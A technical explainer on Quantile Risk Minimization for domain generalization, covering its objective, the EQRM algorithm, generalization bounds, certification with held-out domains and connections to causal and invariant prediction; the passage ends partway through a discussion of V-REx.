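# Quantile Risk Minimization: Cian Eastwood and colleagues' method for predicting well in most new domains

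## Average-case, worst-case and high-probability goals

Quantile Risk Minimization (QRM) is a training objective for machine-learning models that must work on data from new sources, such as a hospital that supplied none of the training data. The goal is a predictor that does well on a new source with a chosen probability α, say 0.9, instead of on average or in the worst case. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues proposed QRM in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Cian Eastwood, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and the University of Edinburgh, and Alexander Robey, of the University of Pennsylvania, contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Shashank Singh, Julius von Kügelgen, Hamed Hassani, George Pappas and Bernhard Schölkopf.

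### Domains and risk

A domain, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, each camera trap is a domain, and the task is to identify which of 182 species a photograph shows. Traps differ in equipment, lighting and the animals that tend to walk past. A model that has learned to associate a certain clearing with deer may do very well at that trap and badly at the next one. The dataset has 243 traps for training and 48 others for testing. This is an example of domain generalization, in which a model is trained on several domains and then makes predictions in new ones.

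The risk of a predictor $f$ in a domain $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$\mathcal{R}^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

where $P_e$ is the domain's distribution over inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$, and $\ell$ scores each prediction. A predictor therefore has as many risks as there are domains. One predictor may be better at some traps and worse at others, so a training objective needs some rule for turning the whole collection of risks into a single number.

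The oldest rule in domain generalization is the average. Let $Q$ be a probability distribution over all the domains that might turn up. The average-case goal is

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[\mathcal{R}^e(f)\big].$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way of training on pooled data, approximates the average-case goal when every domain contributes the same number of examples. Eastwood and colleagues object that doing well on average provably does not make a predictor robust, since it can still do badly on large subsets of the domains.

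Later work turned to the worst case,

$$\min_{f}\; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} \mathcal{R}^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all possible domains. Here the complaint is that the solutions are too conservative: the predictor gives up accuracy at ordinary traps to guard against a trap that will hardly ever exist. There is also a more basic difficulty. Nobody can solve this problem from a finite sample of domains without restricting how domains may differ, because nothing in 243 sets of photographs limits how bad the pictures from some other camera could be. Earlier methods supply a restriction by assumption, for instance that only the distribution of the inputs changes. Eastwood and colleagues answer that such assumptions are hard to justify, and impossible to test, where the cause of the shift is unknown.

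### The quantile objective

Eastwood and colleagues keep the distribution $Q$ and use it to discount improbable domains. The most cautious way to do that is to replace the maximum with the essential supremum, the smallest risk level that the predictor stays at or below with probability one. This ignores only sets of domains with total probability zero, and it usually changes nothing. The two problems are identical if the domains form a discrete set and each has positive probability. They are also identical if risk varies continuously across a continuous range of domains and $Q$ gives positive probability to every small neighbourhood. For example, if each domain is a rotation angle for handwritten digits, an angle with very high risk has neighbours that are nearly as bad, and together they have positive probability.

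So Eastwood and colleagues relax "with probability one" to "with probability at least α":

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big\{\mathcal{R}^e(f)\le t\big\}\ge \alpha.$$

The quantity $t$ is a risk level, and the problem is to find the predictor for which the lowest such level will do.

They then rewrite the problem in terms of risks alone. Drawing a domain at random from $Q$ and recording the risk of $f$ there gives a random number, and the distribution of that number is the risk distribution of $f$, written $T_f$. The smallest $t$ that satisfies the constraint is the α-quantile of this distribution, which gives QRM in its final form:

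$$\min_{f}\; F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha), \qquad F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)=\inf\Big\{t:\Pr_{R\sim T_f}\{R\le t\}\ge\alpha\Big\}.$$

Rewriting the goal in terms of a distribution over risks is mathematically trivial but important in practice. Nobody can write down a distribution over camera traps that captures all the ways lenses, forests and animal populations vary. A risk distribution is one-dimensional, and each training domain provides one observation of it. The rewriting loses some information, since fog at one trap and an unfamiliar species at another may produce the same risk and so be treated as the same.

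At α = 1 the objective is the worst-case problem in its essential-supremum form. At α = 0.5 it minimises the median risk, which matches the average-case goal only if the mean and median coincide for every predictor under consideration, a demanding condition. On the iWildCam test traps, Eastwood and colleagues' ERM model has a mean risk of 1.31 and a median of 0.76, so a few high-risk traps pull the mean well above the typical trap's risk.

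Both ways of writing the objective have a long history in other fields. In finance, the α-quantile of a distribution of losses is called the value at risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk at level 0.99 is 10 million, it should lose no more than that on 99 days in 100. Control engineers call the constrained version a chance constraint, a requirement that must hold with a given probability over random disturbances. They use it because designs that withstand every disturbance tend to be overly cautious or require too much computation. Eastwood and colleagues give the same reason for their approach, and say that nobody had yet applied the idea to domain generalization.

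### Ten domains and three predictors

An example that is not from the paper shows how much the goals can differ. Suppose there are ten equally likely domains and three predictors to choose from.

| Predictor | Risk across the ten domains | Mean | Maximum | 0.9-quantile | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 in nine, 0.90 in one | 0.18 | 0.90 | **0.10** | 0.90 |
| B | 0.25 in all ten | 0.25 | **0.25** | 0.25 | **0.25** |
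| C | 0.02 in five, 0.30 in five | **0.16** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

C has the lowest mean, B the lowest maximum and A the lowest 0.9-quantile. C illustrates the complaint about averages, since its risk is 0.30 in half of the domains. A low mean does limit how many domains can have high risk, though. Because losses are not negative here, a mean of 0.16 means that at most 0.16/0.30, or 53%, of domains can have a risk of 0.30 or more, and C is close to that limit. B illustrates the complaint about the worst case, since it avoids a disaster in one domain but has two and a half times A's risk in the other nine.

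QRM selects C for α up to 0.5, where C's quantile is 0.02. It selects A for α above 0.5 and up to 0.9, and B for α above 0.9. C has both the lowest median and the lowest mean, but only by coincidence. If C's risk in its five bad domains were 0.60 instead of 0.30, its mean would rise to 0.31 and A would have the lowest mean, while C's median would stay at 0.02.

A is also the main argument against the objective. Its 0.9-quantile is 0.10 whether its risk in the tenth domain is 0.11, 0.90 or 900, because a quantile takes no account of how bad things get beyond it. If the domains are hospitals, QRM at α = 0.9 ranks first a predictor that is close to useless in one of them. Worse, the objective gives training a reason to produce such predictors, since any improvement at nine hospitals is worth having at any cost to the tenth. One can reply that α states the tolerated failure rate openly, and that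 anyone who finds one in ten too many can raise it. That shrinks the share of domains that the objective leaves out, but it still puts no price on what happens in them. (The practical algorithm is somewhat less indifferent, because it smooths the observed risks before it computes the quantile, and an outlier then stretches the estimated tail.)

### The superquantile alternative

There is a standard remedy, and Eastwood and colleagues set it out in an appendix. The superquantile, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average risk over the worst fraction 1 − α of domains. For a continuous risk distribution it is

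$$\mathrm{SQ}_\alpha(f) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim T_f}\big[R \,\big|\, R\ge F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)\big].$$

With only ten domains this formula misleads. All of A's risks are at least 0.10, its 0.9-quantile, so the formula would average over all ten domains and return 0.18, and A would look best of the three. A more general definition avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{SQ}_\alpha(f)=\min_{t}\Big\{t+\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim T_f}\big[\max(R-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

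For A, setting $t$ = 0.10 gives 0.10 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.90, the mean of the worst tenth, so B comes first. But at α = 0.3, where the superquantile averages over the worst seven domains, A leads narrowly with 0.214, against 0.220 for C and 0.25 for B, even though the calculation now includes A's 0.90.

The superquantile also links goals like QRM's to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a predictor to do well under the worst distribution in some set. The superquantile equals the highest average risk that an adversary can reach by reweighting the domains, provided no domain gets more than 1/(1 − α) times its normal weight. In the ten-domain example, the normal weight is 0.1. At α = 0, the adversary cannot change the weights, so the superquantile is the mean. At α = 0.5, the limit is 0.2 per domain, so the adversary spreads the weight over the worst five. At α = 0.9, the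 limit reaches 1 and all the weight can go to a single domain, which is why the table's last column repeats the maximum. GroupDRO, a method by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, puts no such limit on the weights, so it trains on whichever group of training data currently has the highest risk.

The quantile is preferable mainly because it is tied directly to a probability. The α-quantile is the lowest upper bound on risk that holds with probability α. The superquantile is never smaller than the quantile, so it is also an upper bound at that level, but usually a loose one. Eastwood and colleagues also regard QRM and DRO as fundamentally different in their ability to generalize. This difference comes largely from smoothing. A reweighted average of observed risks can never exceed the largest risk seen in training, whereas the tail of a smoothed risk distribution extends beyond it. But one could also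 take the superquantile of a smoothed distribution, so this is an argument for smoothing more than for the quantile. The superquantile looks like the better objective for anyone who cares how high the risk gets in the worst domains, and the case for QRM depends on users who think in terms of a success rate.

### Choosing α

Such users would need to be able to choose α. Eastwood and colleagues present this as a strength of the method. Many competing methods have a penalty weight with no natural unit, which makes it hard to choose between trained models when the test domains are not available. Practitioners can have a view on a probability of success, and Eastwood and colleagues suggest that a medical application could come with a level specified in advance.

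This reading depends on having many training domains, drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones. The paper's own experiments mostly treat α as one more setting to tune. On DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks with four or six domains each, Eastwood and colleagues sampled α at random between 0.5 and 0.99 and used validation data to choose the value. They also tested the method on ColoredMNIST, a toy task in which the model sorts handwritten digits into low and high, and the colour of the digit is an easy but unreliable clue. With two training domains, they tried five values from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and picked the best using data from the test domain, which is customary for this benchmark but, they concede, "not ideal". At 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α is too close to 1 to be a realistic success rate and instead works as a weight on how much the risks differ between domains, much like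 the penalty weights it was supposed to improve on.

Another objection is that the person who trains the model may be the wrong person to choose its goal. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who builds diagnostic software from European hospital data without knowing where doctors will use it. A doctor at a hospital much like those in the data might reasonably want good average performance, while one in an unfamiliar setting might want protection against the worst case. The engineer has to choose before knowing who the users will be, and more training data will not show where the software will be used. Singh, Chau and colleagues count QRM, DRO and average-case training among the methods that require this early choice. They also note that a model built around one user's preference serves the next user badly, and that the same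 user's beliefs may change.

Singh and colleagues propose training a single model that takes the level as an extra input. At the time of use, the operator sets this level, λ, anywhere from 0 (the average) to 1 (the worst case), and the model behaves as if it had been trained for the superquantile at that level. Training has to cover all levels together, so at each step the algorithm looks for the mixture of levels whose combined gradient is smallest. In theory, a small enough step using that gradient improves performance at some levels and worsens it at none. Singh and colleagues reject the more obvious approach of weighting all levels equally, because they think choosing equal weights already assumes something definite about what users want.

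They judge the model by its maximum regret, the largest gap between its superquantile and that of the best model for the same level, across all levels an operator might pick. On simulated data with 250 training domains, their model's maximum regret was 0.87, against 2.01 for a model trained for the worst case and 6.18 for one trained for the average. On bicycle-rental records, with the four seasons of one year as training domains and those of the next as test domains, the figures were 0.42, 0.66 and 4.81.

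Neither of those experiments includes Empirical QRM (EQRM), the practical algorithm for QRM, but an experiment on a variant of ColoredMNIST does. It has ten training domains, and in most of them red digits are nearly always low. In a test domain where red digits are always low, Singh and colleagues' model reached 95.8% accuracy and EQRM 67.8%. Where the association is fully reversed, EQRM was slightly ahead, at 72.1% to 70.3%. Singh and colleagues set λ to 0 for the familiar kind of domain and close to 1 for the unfamiliar kind, while EQRM ran at a single level near the worst case. The 28-point gap therefore mostly reflects the advantage of knowing in advance which kind of domain the model will face. An operator with that knowledge could also train and keep two EQRM models with different α and switch between them, but the comparison doesn't include this option.

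On the standard version of the task, which has two training domains and reverses the colour clue at test time, EQRM instead outperforms the imprecise model, with 71.4% accuracy against 28.4% when each method uses its better starting point. Neither training domain has the reversed clue, so reweighting the observed risks cannot prepare a model for it. Adding a penalty on the variance of the risks raised the imprecise model's accuracy to 71.4% as well. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that training for all risk levels takes more computation, and that operators may not know their own level. Letting operators choose the level does not help those who cannot tell which one they need.

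Following the statistician Peter Walley, they also argue that anyone who accepts a definite probability distribution $Q$ over domains has in effect returned to assuming that training and deployment data come from one distribution. This is exactly right for the average-case goal, because the average risk over domains is the risk on a mixture of them. The point is less damaging to QRM, whose objective depends on how risk is divided between domains. For example, a predictor with risk 0.25 in every domain and one with risk 0 in three quarters of domains and 1 in the rest have the same risk on the mixture, but their 0.9-quantiles are 0.25 and 1. QRM still assumes that domains, such as camera traps, come from a single distribution, even though it no longer assumes this of individual photographs.

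## Estimating the quantile from a limited number of domains

A developer can't observe the α-quantile of the risk distribution directly and has only one average loss per training domain, sometimes from just a handful of domains. EQRM fits a smooth distribution to these losses and minimises its α-quantile. Whether α is still the probability of success depends on how good the fit is and where the domains came from.

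### The algorithm

EQRM repeats four steps until training converges. It computes the predictor's average loss, or risk, in each of the $m$ training domains, fits a probability distribution to these risks, and finds the α-quantile $q$ of that distribution. Then it takes a small gradient step on the predictor's parameters θ to lower $q$, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta q$, where η is the learning rate. Any fitting method works as long as $q$ is a differentiable function of the risks.

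The simplest fit is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the training risks. Its α-quantile is

$$q = \hat\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The multiplier $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 0 at α = 0.5, 1.28 at α = 0.9 and 2.33 at α = 0.99, so α sets a price on variation between domains.

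In an invented example, predictor P has risks of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in three training domains, so its mean is 0.30 and its standard deviation is 0.10. Predictor R has a risk of 0.36 in all three. At α = 0.5 each estimate equals the mean, so P is preferred. At α = 0.9 P's estimate rises to 0.30 + 1.28 × 0.10 = 0.43, while R's stays at 0.36 because its risk doesn't vary, so R is preferred. The two estimates are equal when the multiplier on the standard deviation is 0.6, which is near α = 0.73.

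The same formula can make EQRM prefer a predictor that does no better in any training domain. If each of P's risks were 0.04 lower, at 0.16, 0.26 and 0.36, P would do at least as well as R in every training domain. Yet P's estimated quantile at α = 0.9 would be 0.39, and EQRM would still prefer R. True quantiles could not produce this ranking, because lowering a predictor's risk in some domains without raising it in others cannot raise any of its quantiles. The preference for R makes sense only if the spread of P's risks across three domains is taken as a sign that P will do worse in some new domains.

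Training steps behave the same way. For the original P at α = 0.9, the derivatives of $q$ with respect to the three risks are about −0.31, 0.33 and 0.97. EQRM therefore puts the most weight on reducing the worst domain's risk, and it can also lower $q$ by raising the best domain's risk.

### Kernel smoothing and its bandwidth

When they know nothing about the shape of the risk distribution, Eastwood and colleagues use kernel density estimation instead, which places a small normal curve on each observed risk and averages the curves. The estimated probability that a risk is at most $x$ is

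$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-R_i}{h}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is the risk in domain $i$, Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the bandwidth $h$ is the width of each curve. There is no formula for the quantile of this average, so EQRM searches for it by bisection. The α-quantile of the average must lie between the lowest and the highest α-quantile of the individual curves. For P at α = 0.9, with the default bandwidth of 0.085, these are 0.31 and 0.51. EQRM tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer, and repeats this up to 32 times. The answer is 0.45, a little above the Gaussian version's 0.43.

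Both figures exceed 0.40, the largest risk that P had in training. The raw distribution of three risks could not produce them, because it gives zero probability to anything above the largest observation. In the smoothed version, half of the curve centered on the largest training risk lies above that risk, so at least 1/(2$m$) of the total probability does too. With ten domains, every α above 0.95 gives an estimate beyond anything seen in training, and as α approaches 1 the estimate grows without limit unless all the risks are equal. Eastwood and colleagues call this risk extrapolation, a term from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues. The bandwidth determines how far the estimate extrapolates, so choosing it means making an assumption about the tail that a few domains can hardly confirm.

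They tried three bandwidth rules. The default, the Gaussian-optimal rule $h = (4/3m)^{0.2}\,\hat\sigma$, worked well. Silverman's rule of thumb, $h = m^{-0.2}\min(\hat\sigma, \mathrm{IQR}/1.34)$, worked very well. Here IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the risks. Setting the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of risks worked poorly. Their results for α close to 1 require that the spread of the risks vanish whenever the bandwidth does, and only the Gaussian-optimal rule guarantees this.

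The choice between the two good rules can change which predictor EQRM picks. Suppose the training set is the ten domains of the earlier example, where predictor A had a risk of 0.10 in nine domains and 0.90 in the tenth, and B had 0.25 in all ten. At α = 0.8, A has the lower raw quantile, 0.10 against B's 0.25. The Gaussian-optimal rule gives A a bandwidth of 0.17 and an estimated quantile of 0.31, which is higher than B's 0.25, so EQRM picks B. Under Silverman's rule, A's bandwidth is zero because the middle half of its risks are identical. Its estimate stays at 0.10, so EQRM picks A, even though A fails badly in one domain out of ten.

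Large datasets require a further approximation, because computing every domain's full loss at every step would take too long. For iWildCam, Eastwood and colleagues used batches of 32 photographs from 8 camera traps, which gives eight risks per step, each averaged over about four photographs. Chance differences between photographs widen the spread of these averages, so the quantile that EQRM lowers at each step roughly approximates the quantile over all 243 training traps.

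### The generalization bound

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, given enough domains and enough data in each, the estimated quantile is a reliable guide to the true one. Their simplified theorem states that, with high probability over the training data,

$$\sup_{f}\Big|F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha-\varepsilon_2)-F^{-1}_{\hat T_f}(\alpha)\Big|\le\varepsilon_1 .$$

Here $T_f$ is the true risk distribution of predictor $f$ and $\hat T_f$ is the fitted one. The error in risk, $\varepsilon_1$, goes to zero as the number of samples per domain grows, and the error in probability, $\varepsilon_2$, goes to zero as the number of domains grows. More samples per domain cannot make up for too few domains, or the reverse. For example, a million photographs from each of five camera traps would give very precise estimates of the predictor's risk at those five traps, but its risk at a sixth would remain almost as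 uncertain as before.

The full theorem, in an appendix, is one-sided. It guarantees that

$$F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha-B-\varepsilon)\le F^{-1}_{\hat T_f}(\alpha)+t\quad\text{for every } f,$$

except with probability at most $\delta + 8\,\mathcal N\, e^{-m\varepsilon^2/(64L)}$. The term $t$ covers the error from limited samples within domains, and δ is the chance that this error exceeds $t$ somewhere. $B$ is the bias that smoothing introduces, $\mathcal N$ measures the variety of risk distributions that the fitting method can produce, and $L$ measures how strongly the fitted distribution reacts to changes in the raw one. With α = 0.9, no bias and ε = 0.05, a predictor with an estimated quantile of 0.30 would have a risk of at most 0.30 + $t$ in at least 85% of domains.

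So the full theorem limits how optimistic the estimate can be, which is what matters for safety. It does not limit how pessimistic the estimate can be, although the absolute value in the simplified version suggests that it does. Pessimism matters for a separate claim in the appendix, that EQRM's choice approaches the best achievable quantile, because EQRM could reject the best predictor if the estimate for that predictor is too pessimistic. In the August 2023 version of the paper, Eastwood and colleagues thank Minsu Kim for finding an error in an earlier proof of the full theorem.

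The theorem assumes that the domains are independent draws from one distribution and that the predictors generalize within each domain. It assumes nothing about the kind of shift between domains. It needs smoothing because the guarantee must hold for every predictor at once, which the proof handles by approximating all possible risk distributions with a finite list of length $\mathcal N$. Without smoothing, no finite list is enough. A predictor with the same risk in every domain has a distribution function that jumps from 0 to 1 at that risk, and two such functions with jumps at different places differ by 1 between the jumps, however close together they are. Smoothing turns the jumps into slopes but introduces the bias $B$.

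For kernel smoothing, Eastwood and colleagues work out the best compromise between bias and variety. They assume that the loss is bounded and that the true distribution function of every predictor's risk is smooth to degree β. The error in probability then shrinks in proportion to $((\log m)/m)^{\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. For β = 1 that is roughly the cube root of 1/$m$, so halving the error takes about eight times as many domains. The smoothness assumption rules out any predictor with equal risk in every domain, because its distribution function jumps, even though EQRM is supposed to find exactly this kind of predictor as α approaches 1.

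The constants make the bound very loose. Suppose $\mathcal N$ and $L$ are both 1, the most favourable realistic case, and there is no bias or sampling error within domains. For an error of at most 0.05 in α with 95% confidence, $8e^{-m(0.05)^2/64}$ must be at most 0.05, which takes about 130,000 domains. (A tighter constant in the last step of the proof would halve this figure.) With iWildCam's 243 training traps, the bound on the error in α is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. For OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of molecules with 44,930 training domains, the bound would be 0.085, but its domains hold only 3.6 molecules on average, so $t$ would be large.

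The estimates can still be good. In a simulated regression with 1,000 domains, Eastwood and colleagues found that training at a given α produced the lowest risk at the matching true quantile, though the estimates became less accurate with fewer domains. They acknowledge that the bound needs many domains to be tight and that with few domains α still controls caution, "but with a less precise interpretation". For the datasets in common use, the theorem justifies the method in the limit of many domains but does not support reading α as a success rate.

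### Checking a finished predictor

A developer who wants to know how well one finished predictor works needs far fewer domains. The developer can test it on $m$ new domains, drawn independently and not used in training. The probability that the risk in any one of them is below the true α-quantile is at most α, so the probability that all $m$ risks are below it is at most $\alpha^m$. The largest of the $m$ risks is therefore at or above the α-quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha^m$. For 95% confidence, this takes 29 domains at α = 0.9 and 299 at α = 0.99. The developer can then state with 95% confidence that the predictor's risk is at or below the largest observed value in at least 90% or 99% of domains, respectively.

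The difference between 29 and 130,000 arises mainly because training searches a huge class of predictors for the lowest estimate, and some predictors will have low estimates by luck. The bound has to rule out such luck across the whole class, whereas the new domains test a single predictor chosen without them. Even using the new domains to choose among ten candidates would raise the requirement only from 29 to 51.

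A weakness of this check is that the largest of 29 risks may be far above the 0.9-quantile. Using the second largest gives a lower figure but requires 46 domains. The check also works for any predictor, including one from ordinary average-loss training, so the developer would have to show by comparison that EQRM lowers the certified risk.

A held-out domain also provides only a limited sample, so its true risk remains uncertain. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, address both kinds of uncertainty for software agents that must act in many tasks, which play the role of domains. They run the agent repeatedly in each sampled task and compute a lower confidence limit on its performance there. Then they count the tasks whose limit falls short of a required level, and convert the count into a lower bound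 on the probability that the agent meets that level in a new task. Their formula accounts for the chance that some of the limits are wrong.

Uncertainty about an agent's performance within each task noticeably weakens the guarantee. With the settings that Schnitzer and colleagues use in their experiments, the formula certifies that an agent that passes in all 250 sampled tasks will succeed in about 94% of new tasks, at 99% confidence. Knowing its performance in each task exactly would raise that to 98%. (This calculation is not in their paper.) Their certificates stayed close to success rates measured on far larger sets of trial runs, including for simulated walking robots. The number of tasks required does not grow with the complexity of the agent's surroundings.

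### Independent draws from one distribution

Schnitzer and colleagues could sample their tasks at random because they generated them by computer, for example by varying a robot's mass and size. In *Manifold meta-learning for reduced-complexity neural system identification*, Forgione, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) likewise learn from simulated datasets with randomised physical parameters. Tasks and datasets generated this way are independent by construction. Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future research the case where real tasks are distributed differently from the simulated ones.

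The assumption that domains are independent is much harder to defend with real domains. Eastwood and colleagues say that it is "rarely true in practice", since hospitals, for instance, share funders and service providers. Dependent domains provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose that 30 held-out hospitals belong to 10 chains, and that a predictor has the same risk at every hospital in a chain. The largest of the 30 risks then has only a 65% chance of reaching the 0.9-quantile, compared with 96% for 30 independent hospitals.

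Eastwood and colleagues propose to fix this through data collection. A developer would select 100 US hospitals at random, gather and label their data, train with the desired α, and deploy the system in all US hospitals, where it would succeed with probability of about α. Random selection handles the problem of shared funders well, because a random sample represents the full list of hospitals even if those hospitals resemble one another. The plan is less reliable if some hospitals refuse to share data, since they may differ from those that agree, or if hospitals change after the sample is taken. Eastwood and colleagues mention new hospitals, cost and time as weaknesses.

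The plan also needs a held-out sample. With 100 training hospitals, the generalization bound is too loose to guarantee anything, so the claim that the system will stay within its risk level in a fraction "about α" of new hospitals would rest on the fitted distribution alone. Training on 71 hospitals and keeping 29 for a final check would provide a guarantee at α = 0.9, but only for the risk level certified by that check. If that level is too high for clinical use, the system is still inadequate, even if it stays within the level in nine hospitals out of ten.

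Eastwood and colleagues defend their assumption that domains are drawn independently by again arguing that rival assumptions, such as that only the inputs change, cannot be tested when the cause of the shift is unknown. This claim is too strong for the training domains, where labelled data can show that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. It is correct for unseen domains, but independence is no easier to test there. The better argument for assuming independent draws is that a developer can sometimes make them independent through sampling, whereas nobody can arrange for hospitals to differ only in their inputs.

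Recent theory has mostly kept the assumption and improved the results that follow from it. *Rural Readiness* (2026) gives a guarantee for new domains drawn from the same distribution as the observed ones, and it needs fewer domains than a 2025 analysis by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. It uses the domain shattering dimension, which that analysis introduced to measure how flexibly a class of predictors can succeed on some domains while failing on others. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) constructs a set of distributions that will probably contain the next one drawn. The error from having few source distributions shrinks as the inverse square root of their number, and the bound stays the same when each source is known only through a finite sample.

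Other work does not assume that domains are drawn at random, but it guarantees less about new ones. Two papers take this approach using conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) guarantees that probability at each hospital that supplied data, even when nobody knows which of them a patient comes from, but not at other hospitals. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) allows for a new environment that mixes known domains in unknown proportions. That could describe a hospital whose patients resemble those of several others, but not one with a new type of scanner. Eastwood and colleagues suggest relaxing independence in a different way, by modeling how domains depend on one another, for instance over time.

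## From high α to invariant and causal prediction

As α approaches 1, EQRM penalizes differences in risk between domains more and more heavily, until it selects only predictors whose training risks are equal. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best of these is the causal predictor, which uses only the direct causes of the outcome and gives them their true effects. This result links QRM to older research on finding causes by looking for what stays the same when domains change.

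### One cause and one effect

Eastwood and colleagues illustrate the result with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1,\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y,\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2.$$

Here $X_1$ causes the outcome $Y$, which in turn causes $X_2$. For example, $Y$ could be the severity of an illness, $X_1$ the patient's exposure and $X_2$ a test result. The noise terms are independent and normal, with variances $\sigma_1^2=1$, $\sigma_Y^2=2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. Only $\sigma_2^2$ differs between domains, as it would if some hospitals had less precise tests. A linear predictor with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ has the risk (mean squared error)

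$$(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+\beta_2^2\sigma_2^2 .$$

The causal predictor has weights 1 and 0, so its risk is 2 in every domain. Fitting a predictor to a domain with $\sigma_2^2=1$ gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and a risk of only 0.67 there, because $X_2$ is a precise clue. In a domain with $\sigma_2^2=16$, however, the same predictor has a risk of 7.33. It beats the causal predictor wherever $\sigma_2^2$ is below 4. (The calculations with this model are not from the paper, except where the text attributes them to it.)

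QRM has an exact solution here. The risk of any predictor that uses $X_2$ rises with $\sigma_2^2$, so the α-quantile of its risk is its risk in the domain where $\sigma_2^2$ equals its own α-quantile, $s$. Minimising that quantile means fitting the predictor to that one domain, which gives $X_2$ a weight of $2/(2+s)$. Eastwood and colleagues draw $\sigma_2$ from a lognormal distribution with median 1 and parameter 0.5. If 0.5 is the standard deviation of $\log\sigma_2$, the weight on $X_2$ falls from 0.67 at α = 0.5 to 0.36 at α = 0.9 and 0.16 at α = 0.99, while the quantile risk rises from 0.67 to 1.29 and 1.67. As α approaches 1, the weight approaches 0 and the risk approaches 2, the values for the causal predictor. In their simulation, with 1,000 domains and 200,000 samples in each, the fitted weights approach 1 and 0 as α rises, and the risk distribution narrows to a spike at the causal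 predictor's risk.

The exact solution converges to the causal predictor as α approaches 1 only because a lognormal variable has no upper limit. If $\sigma_2^2$ never exceeded 4, QRM at α = 1 would give $X_2$ a weight of 1/3, and its risk would be at most 1.33 in every domain, compared with 2 for the causal predictor. EQRM would still move towards the causal predictor as α approached 1, because its fitted distribution has no upper limit even when the true one does. The general result about causes therefore concerns the smoothed estimate, and the predictor it leads to can be worse in every domain than the one the true quantile would select.

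Ignoring $X_2$ increases the risk in most domains. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a later paper co-written by Eastwood, uses invariant predictions to harness spurious features instead of discarding them. The linear model shows why this can work. $X_2$ scatters around the causal prediction, $X_1$, with variance $2+\sigma_2^2$. A developer who knows the model can estimate this variance from unlabelled data in a new domain, work out $\sigma_2^2$, and refit the weight on $X_2$ without labels. The risk is then $2\sigma_2^2/(2+\sigma_2^2)$, which is always below 2.

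### Earlier searches for invariance

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of an outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same when something interferes with the other variables. Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this fact to look for the causes. For every possible set of features, it tests whether one regression fits all domains with the same distribution of errors. It then keeps only the features common to all the sets that pass. With high probability, every feature it keeps is a direct cause of the outcome.

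In the linear model, $X_1$ alone passes the test. Any set that contains $X_2$ fails, because its best weights change with $\sigma_2^2$. The empty set also passes, because $Y$ has a variance of 3 in every domain. The method returns only the features shared by every passing set, so here it returns no causes. If $\sigma_1^2$ varied too, the empty set would fail and the method would correctly return $X_1$. This caution suits a scientist who wants to avoid false causal claims, but the method is impractical for images, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature and single pixels are rarely meaningful causes.

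Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) brought the idea to neural networks. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation of the data on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. That problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version trains a single predictor $f$ to minimise

$$\sum_{e}\Big[\mathcal R^e(f)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{\partial}{\partial w}\mathcal R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

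The penalty measures whether scaling the predictor's outputs up or down would lower the risk in any domain. For the causal predictor in the linear model, the derivative is zero in every domain. For the predictor with weights 1/3 and 2/3, it is zero at $\sigma_2^2=1$ but 13.3 at $\sigma_2^2=16$, where smaller outputs would lower the risk.

IRM's guarantee is limited. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the main theorem covers linear representations and classifiers and requires sufficiently diverse training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's condition in training but behaves almost exactly like one from ordinary training when a test domain is far enough from the training domains.

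Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare risks instead of classifiers. Their method, V-REx, minimises the sum of the training risks plus β times their variance:

$$\sum_{e}\mathcal R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathcal R^{1}(f),\dots,\mathcal R^{m}(f)\big).$$

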